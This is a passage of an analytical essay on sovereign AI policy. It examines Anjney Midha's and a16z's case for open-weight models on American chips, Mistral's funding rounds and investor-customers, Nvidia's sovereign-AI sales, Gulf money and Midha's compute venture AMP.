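Open weights protect a weaker partner because nobody can take the model back, but this also means it can't be withdrawn if it proves dangerous. After researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic could suspend the model for everyone. If it had published the weights, copies would have stayed in use, and anyone with some skill could have removed the remaining safeguards with further training.

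Midha replies that secrecy doesn't work. "If China wants the weights, they're getting the weights right now," he told Labenz, adding that no American laboratory could prevent it. In the May episode he recalled that spies had also got into the Manhattan Project. The summary for a later a16z episode, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), calls the comparison between open source and nuclear risk a mistake.

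The theft argument applies to China and hardly anyone else. A Chinese intelligence service that steals a model has good reason not to share it, but publishing the model also gives it to extortion gangs that could not have stolen it.

Midha's later remarks are also hard to reconcile with this argument. In a 2026 interview that Antoine Buteau summarises, he accused China of "adversarial distillation at scale", which means training its models on the answers of Western ones, and called for a "coordinated Iron Dome" in response. Defending closed models against copying makes sense only if keeping them closed has some value. Distillation is easier to stop than espionage, though, because it requires many requests to the developer's own service.

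The objection matters more for some models than for others. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records doesn't need a model that can carry out cyberattacks. Developers could publish models for ordinary work and hold back the ones with the most dangerous skills. That would give Midha most of what he wants, but it wouldn't help a country that needs the strongest model for its cyber defence.

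### The forecasts of 2025

In June 2025 Midha said that open models trailed closed ones by about six months or less. That estimate has held up fairly well, since in late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed models on general release. Labenz had also asked what would happen if developers kept their strongest models to themselves, and they have since begun to. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to only a small group at first, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. A country that relies on open weights is therefore further behind the strongest closed models than public comparisons suggest.

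Midha's forecast about Huawei's chips also looks plausible so far, though there is less evidence for it. He expected them to run 2025's reasoning models by the end of that year, and thought China could stop needing American chips for inference within two to three years. CSET lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu among the developers that use chips designed in China, including Huawei's Ascend series. Those chips may still handle only a small share of the developers' work, but the inference forecast runs until 2028.

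He was less convincing on how many chips Huawei could make. According to CSET, China has about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, a fifth of America's share. A country that far behind will probably want most of Huawei's chips for itself, so Labenz's doubts now seem better founded than Midha's alarm. The threat could still grow, because China is building data centres in countries such as Malaysia, Uzbekistan and South Africa, which could use Huawei's chips once the company makes enough.

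### Partial sovereignty and the compute coalition

In practice, governments all mix national and open stacks, though they often talk as if they had to choose one or the other. CSET calls this usual outcome "partial sovereignty". India supports its own language models and public computing facilities but relies on American chips and cloud companies. France backs Mistral and buys from Nvidia.

This is close to Midha's options of build, buy or partner, but it doesn't require a country to choose a side. Singapore, which Midha holds up as a model for partners, hasn't chosen one. It funds open models for South-East Asian languages and works with cloud providers from both hypercenters, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud.

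Brookings (2026) recommends something similar, which it calls "managed interdependence". A government maps what it depends on at each layer, spreads its purchases among several suppliers and requires technical standards that let it switch between them. For a buyer, this is better advice than Midha's, which would leave it dependent on one country's suppliers for its most important hardware. The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act also sorts by need. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, it has four tiers, with different requirements for European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

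Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose a coalition of democracies that would pool their land, power, capital and supply chains, speed up approval of one another's data centres and work together on safety research. In Midha's approach, allies mostly buy from America, whereas coalition members would also build for one another. Membership would also be more restricted. Midha is glad to have Saudi Arabia and the Emirates on America's side, although he acknowledges that they don't hold democratic elections and he objects to depending on China because its government is authoritarian. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want most AI computing to stay in democracies, even though the Emirates came top of their own ranking.

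They advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections before spending money on subsidies. A large data centre takes about 42 months in Germany, almost a year and a half longer than in the United States. Cutting that delay would help Germany with or without a coalition. With one, Germany could also run its models in Finland or Canada when it didn't want to depend on a data centre in Texas, though probably still on Nvidia chips.

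## Who gains: Mistral, Nvidia, a16z and the charge of industry-driven nationalism

A country that followed Midha's advice in 2025 would have looked for a non-Chinese partner that could pre-train a strong model and published its weights. Mistral, where Midha sat on the board, was one of the few companies that fitted that description, along with Meta.

Midha himself linked Mistral to sovereign AI in February 2025, three months before a16z's episode on the subject. In Sifted's *A16z's Anjney Midha on backing Mistral, Black Forest Labs* (2025), he said that every major country was asking how to build its AI stack with a partner, and he called Mistral "a leading choice for many of those governments". His advice may still be right, but a minister who takes it should know that Midha sits on Mistral's board.

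### a16z's stake in Mistral

a16z led Mistral's first large funding round in December 2023. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023), from the firm's lawyers, puts the company's value after the round at €2 billion. On the day of the announcement, Midha and Mensch (2023), in *Safety in Numbers*, made the case for open models on a16z's site.

Midha and two colleagues wrote the post explaining a16z's investment. They argued that open-source communities build cheaper, faster and safer software, and didn't mention sovereignty. This supports Midha's later account that the national argument came after the commercial one. It also means that a16z already owned the shares when it developed the national argument.

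Mistral has raised much more since then. Most of the amounts below come from Orrick (2025), Mistral's law firm, and Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The first valuation is from Verdict.

| Date | Raised | Value afterwards | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | about $260 million | Lightspeed |
| December 2023 | €385 million | €2 billion | a16z |
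| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | €5.8 billion | General Catalyst |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | over €21 billion | Samsung Electronics |

a16z put money into every round after the first. Nvidia, already a shareholder, joined the last two. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, paid €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11 per cent and became the main shareholder, according to Reuters' *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). Each round created new shares, so a16z's original holding became a smaller part of the company. Even allowing for that, a share bought in December 2023 had risen roughly sevenfold on paper by September 2026.

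### Buyers who also own shares

In June 2025 Midha asked Labenz to imagine that the shipping company CMA CGM wants to automate its ports and cargo handling but can't tell whether to use one of Mistral's models or DeepSeek's. In giving the example, he didn't mention that CMA CGM had already chosen Mistral as a supplier and owned shares in it. Reuters' *Shipping giant CMA CGM and French AI startup target customer service* (2025) had reported that April on the companies' five-year, €100 million partnership, mainly for customer service and for fact-checking at CMA CGM's French news channels. CMA CGM had invested in Mistral alongside a16z in December 2023.

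The same overlap appeared on a larger scale in August 2026, when Mistral sold capacity in data centres it had mostly not built. Five large organisations committed money for "European Compute Units", which they can exchange for computing time once the machines exist. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reports that the buyers are tied in for around five years with no early exit, and points out that an order from ASML, an investor, is weaker evidence of open-market demand than an order from an unconnected company. The same applies to CMA CGM, also an investor, and less directly to Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution that owns about half of Bpifrance, a public investment bank that holds shares in Mistral. The other two buyers, Amadeus and Capgemini, had no obvious ownership tie to Mistral.

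A shareholder can still be a genuine customer. CMA CGM, for example, says it is rolling out Mistral's tools to thousands of employees. Mistral also says it works with more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC, far more than its investors could account for. Its government customers include AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency.

### What Mistral Compute is

Mistral Compute rents out GPUs, with or without Mistral's software. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) offered the service to countries as well as companies, for anyone "waiting for an alternative to US or China-based cloud and AI providers". It said customers could build their own AI environment and "own it top to bottom".

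The machines belong to Mistral, however, not to them, and Mistral's lenders have a claim on its finances. Seven banks, including Bpifrance, lent the French company $830 million in March 2026 (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*). The loan, most of it French, pays Nvidia for 13,800 chips, at about $60,000 each. They will go in a data centre south of Paris built by Eclairion, which is also French.

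Midha overstated the project's size when he told Labenz that Mistral had just announced "tens to hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Mistral had announced tens of thousands, and The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* reported 18,000 for the first site.

Still, Mistral has built a working system fairly quickly. According to Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first racks arrived in July 2025, the system was doing production work by February 2026, and the first outside customers joined in March. The new chips would bring the French site to 44 megawatts. Mistral is aiming for more than 20 times that, a gigawatt, across Europe by 2030. Even that would be only a third of the three-gigawatt minimum a16z set for a hypercenter in 2024.

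The models running on the machines are also less European than the launch suggested. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) says the platform will offer other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Midha recommended open models on American chips as a template for allies, but he can't have meant Chinese models.

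In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European GPU capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Mistral argued in the same month that France should reserve its cheap nuclear power for European firms and not sell it to American technology giants, according to Stan's *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (2026). Mistral could answer that a European company should own the data centres regardless of who rents them. That is a reasonable industrial policy, but a French hospital gets no extra protection from machines that Microsoft is using, and the CLOUD Act still covers any data Microsoft controls there.

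### Why Nvidia wants countries as customers

Midha spoke frankly to Labenz about Nvidia's motives. Google runs its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and Amazon was trying to tie Anthropic to Amazon's chips. Midha said Nvidia would face a "core existential threat" if two of the three best models ran without its chips by the end of 2025. He thought Huang had understood for years that his biggest customers were "trying to kill him", and had therefore backed new cloud companies that would keep buying Nvidia chips. Midha named CoreWeave, Nebius and, most recently, Mistral.

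Governments fit this plan very well. Google and Amazon have mostly rented out their chips through their own clouds, so a country that wants to avoid American clouds can't easily use them. Unless it turns to Huawei or to AMD, Nvidia's smaller American rival, it will buy from Nvidia. Midha told Labenz that the world would have to choose between a "closed stack" and an "open stack", which in practice was Nvidia's.

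Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in May 2024 that revenue from sovereign AI could approach the high single-digit billions of dollars that year, up from nothing the year before. In August 2025 she said the company was on track for more than $20 billion in the current fiscal year. That would be about a tenth of the $216 billion in total revenue Nvidia later reported for the year. The sovereign AI figure is uncertain because Nvidia decides which sales count as sovereign.

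"Existential" was too strong, since Nvidia's revenue grew by about two thirds that year and the big clouds were still buying heavily. In November 2025 even Anthropic agreed to buy computing power on Nvidia chips, through Microsoft, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Governments are a useful second market for Nvidia and a hedge against the big clouds buying less.

### Gulf money

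a16z has financial ties to Saudi Arabia. In 2023 Sanabil, an investment company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns, listed a16z among the venture firms it backs. The following March, the *New York Times* reported that the sovereign wealth fund was discussing a $40 billion push into AI, with a16z as a possible partner.

Humain, the Saudi company whose launch prompted a16z's sovereign AI episode, has since made deals with two companies whose boards include Midha. In November 2025 it led a $900 million investment in Luma AI, an American developer of video models that a16z also backs. In August 2026 it agreed to work with Mistral on Arabic models and on AI for cybersecurity. Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* values the collaboration "in the hundreds of millions of Euros" and says Mistral may use Humain's data centres.

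Midha disclosed part of this in June 2025, when he told Labenz that data-centre providers and officials from the United States and the Middle East had approached companies he worked with, and that he had been "peripherally involved" in some of the conversations. The Luma and Mistral deals came later, so they can't show what he had in mind at the time. But some of the money Gulf states spend on sovereign AI now reaches companies he helps govern.

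### The case against the sellers

All this invites the charge that technology companies are promoting nationalism to sell chips and models. The outlook they appeal to has an older name, techno-nationalism, the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own technological capability. A critic would say that the companies tell governments what they lack and then offer to supply it. If demand falls short, taxpayers are left with ageing chips. A buyer that no longer relies on Amazon for cloud computing still needs Nvidia's chips. And once a government sees its AI company as a matter of national survival, it will tend to see any rule that slows the company down as helping a rival.

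Grohmann and Costa Barbosa (2025) make the first of these points in *Sovereignty-as-a-Service*, a scholarly paper about big technology companies in general, not about Midha. They argue that these companies have taken over the language of digital sovereignty and redefined sovereignty as something they can sell. Mistral's own definition fits the pattern. It covers whether the customer controls its data, models, computing capacity and finished systems. Like Midha's definition, it leaves out who made the chips, which are the one part that Mistral can't supply without Nvidia.

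The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the industry, has worried more about public money. Its collection *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), published before a16z took up sovereign AI, covers government programmes in several parts of the world and warns that such spending can strengthen the companies that already dominate AI.

Public bodies are involved in Mistral at almost every point. Bpifrance is both a shareholder and a lender, and Caisse des Dépôts is a customer. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the two co-leaders of the 2026 round, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Luxembourg also bought shares, which is a more sensible way for it to pursue sovereignty than building its own model. But Samsung led that round, ASML supplied most of the previous one, and most of the banks behind the chip loan are private.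 The criticism applies better to Saudi Arabia, where the state owns Humain.

A ban on chip sales hurts a country far more slowly than losing its cloud account, so the point about chips is correct but less important than it seems.

The best evidence about regulation comes from Mistral's history before Midha made his national argument. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, partly to protect European developers. Mistral lobbied for lighter rules, helped by Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was an adviser to the company and a shareholder. In February 2024, after negotiators had settled the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said "European regulators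 have been played". Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, made a similar case in *Trojan Horses* (2024).

The lobbying only partly succeeded, since the final Act regulated general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open ones. The charge is also hard to apply to Midha, who told Sifted that Europe's most urgent problem was slow AI adoption by the executives of its largest companies, not its regulators, although faster adoption would also help Mistral. The charge fits a16z better, because in August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules in the United States, arguing in part that they would help China.

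### What his interests do and don't explain

An argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. A fairer test than whether Midha profits is to compare his advice with that of people who have no shares in the suppliers, and to look for bias where the two differ.

Midha, CSET and Brookings agree on most points, since all three favour a mix of control and dependence. The clearest difference is over suppliers. Brookings would spread purchases among several, while Midha wants allies to commit to American chips early. His 30-year argument for committing early has the weakest evidence of any part of his case and is the most useful to Nvidia. Patriotism may explain the argument just as well as commercial interest, since he plainly worries about China, but buyers can seek competing quotes without knowing his motive.

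Governments also had their own reasons to pursue sovereign AI. In 2020, before Mistral existed, Germany and France announced Gaia-X, a project to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign clouds. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi released its open Falcon model in May 2023, two months before Midha joined a16z. The US government itself ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026.

Midha told Labenz that he was also an early investor in Anthropic, which keeps its weights private and runs its models largely on the American clouds that he warned foreign companies about. Anthropic would lose customers if every country took his advice. He would have had little reason to attack closed models if he cared only about his own portfolio, though one could call his investments hedging, since he profits whether open or closed models win.

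His record on disclosure is mixed. His board seat is on a16z's website, Sifted mentioned it when introducing him, and he brought up the Anthropic investment without Labenz asking. The CMA CGM example is harder to excuse. Listeners would take it as evidence that a large company had independently decided it needs what Mistral sells, but CMA CGM had owned part of Mistral for 18 months.

### AMP and American leadership

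Midha left his full-time role at a16z in 2025, two years after joining. The Information reported that he told the firm's staff he was setting up a company, AMP, to "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams". It later reported that he had been trying to raise more than $10 billion for it.

AMP owns no data centres or GPUs. Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash* explains that it pools capacity from several clouds and gives research teams as much as they need at the time, "kind of like a dorm meal plan" in Midha's words. He modelled it on PJM, which runs a shared electricity grid in the eastern United States. The companies AMP invests in buy capacity at cost, and AMP resells the rest at a small profit. In spring 2026 Midha said that thousands of chips were already in use and that several hundred megawatts would follow by the end of the year. If he is right,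 AMP will have access to several times the capacity of Mistral's French site.

AMP suits Midha's original business argument, that AI companies want cheaper and faster computing, but it fits awkwardly with his case for national AI stacks. Its customers give up control of the machines in return for a better price, and they depend on both AMP and the cloud providers it uses. Midha favours pooling mainly because it reduces waste. AMP estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the computing capacity inside independent AI labs sits idle. A small country's national cluster would probably do no better, since its ministries and hospitals mostly work the same hours. Midha could reply that an army should pay for idle machines as it pays for idle tanks, but AMP's logic suggests that countries should share computing capacity for everything less critical.

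a16z has meanwhile changed its emphasis. On 3 July 2026, three days after Washington lifted the order against Fable 5, the firm released a podcast episode subtitled "Why American Tech Must Lead the World". Horowitz, Neuberger and colleagues (2026), in *a16z Goes Global*, discuss the importance of Western technology, trusted partnerships and a16z's plans to help its start-ups expand abroad. The episode's summary does acknowledge that other countries want to build "stronger innovation ecosystems of their own".

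This is compatible with Midha's Marshall Plan but much harder to reconcile with the firm's "must own" language of a year earlier. Midha had wanted only the chips to be American, with the models under local control. The 2026 summary doesn't separate chips from models, and a foreign government could reasonably conclude that a16z would like it to buy American at every layer.
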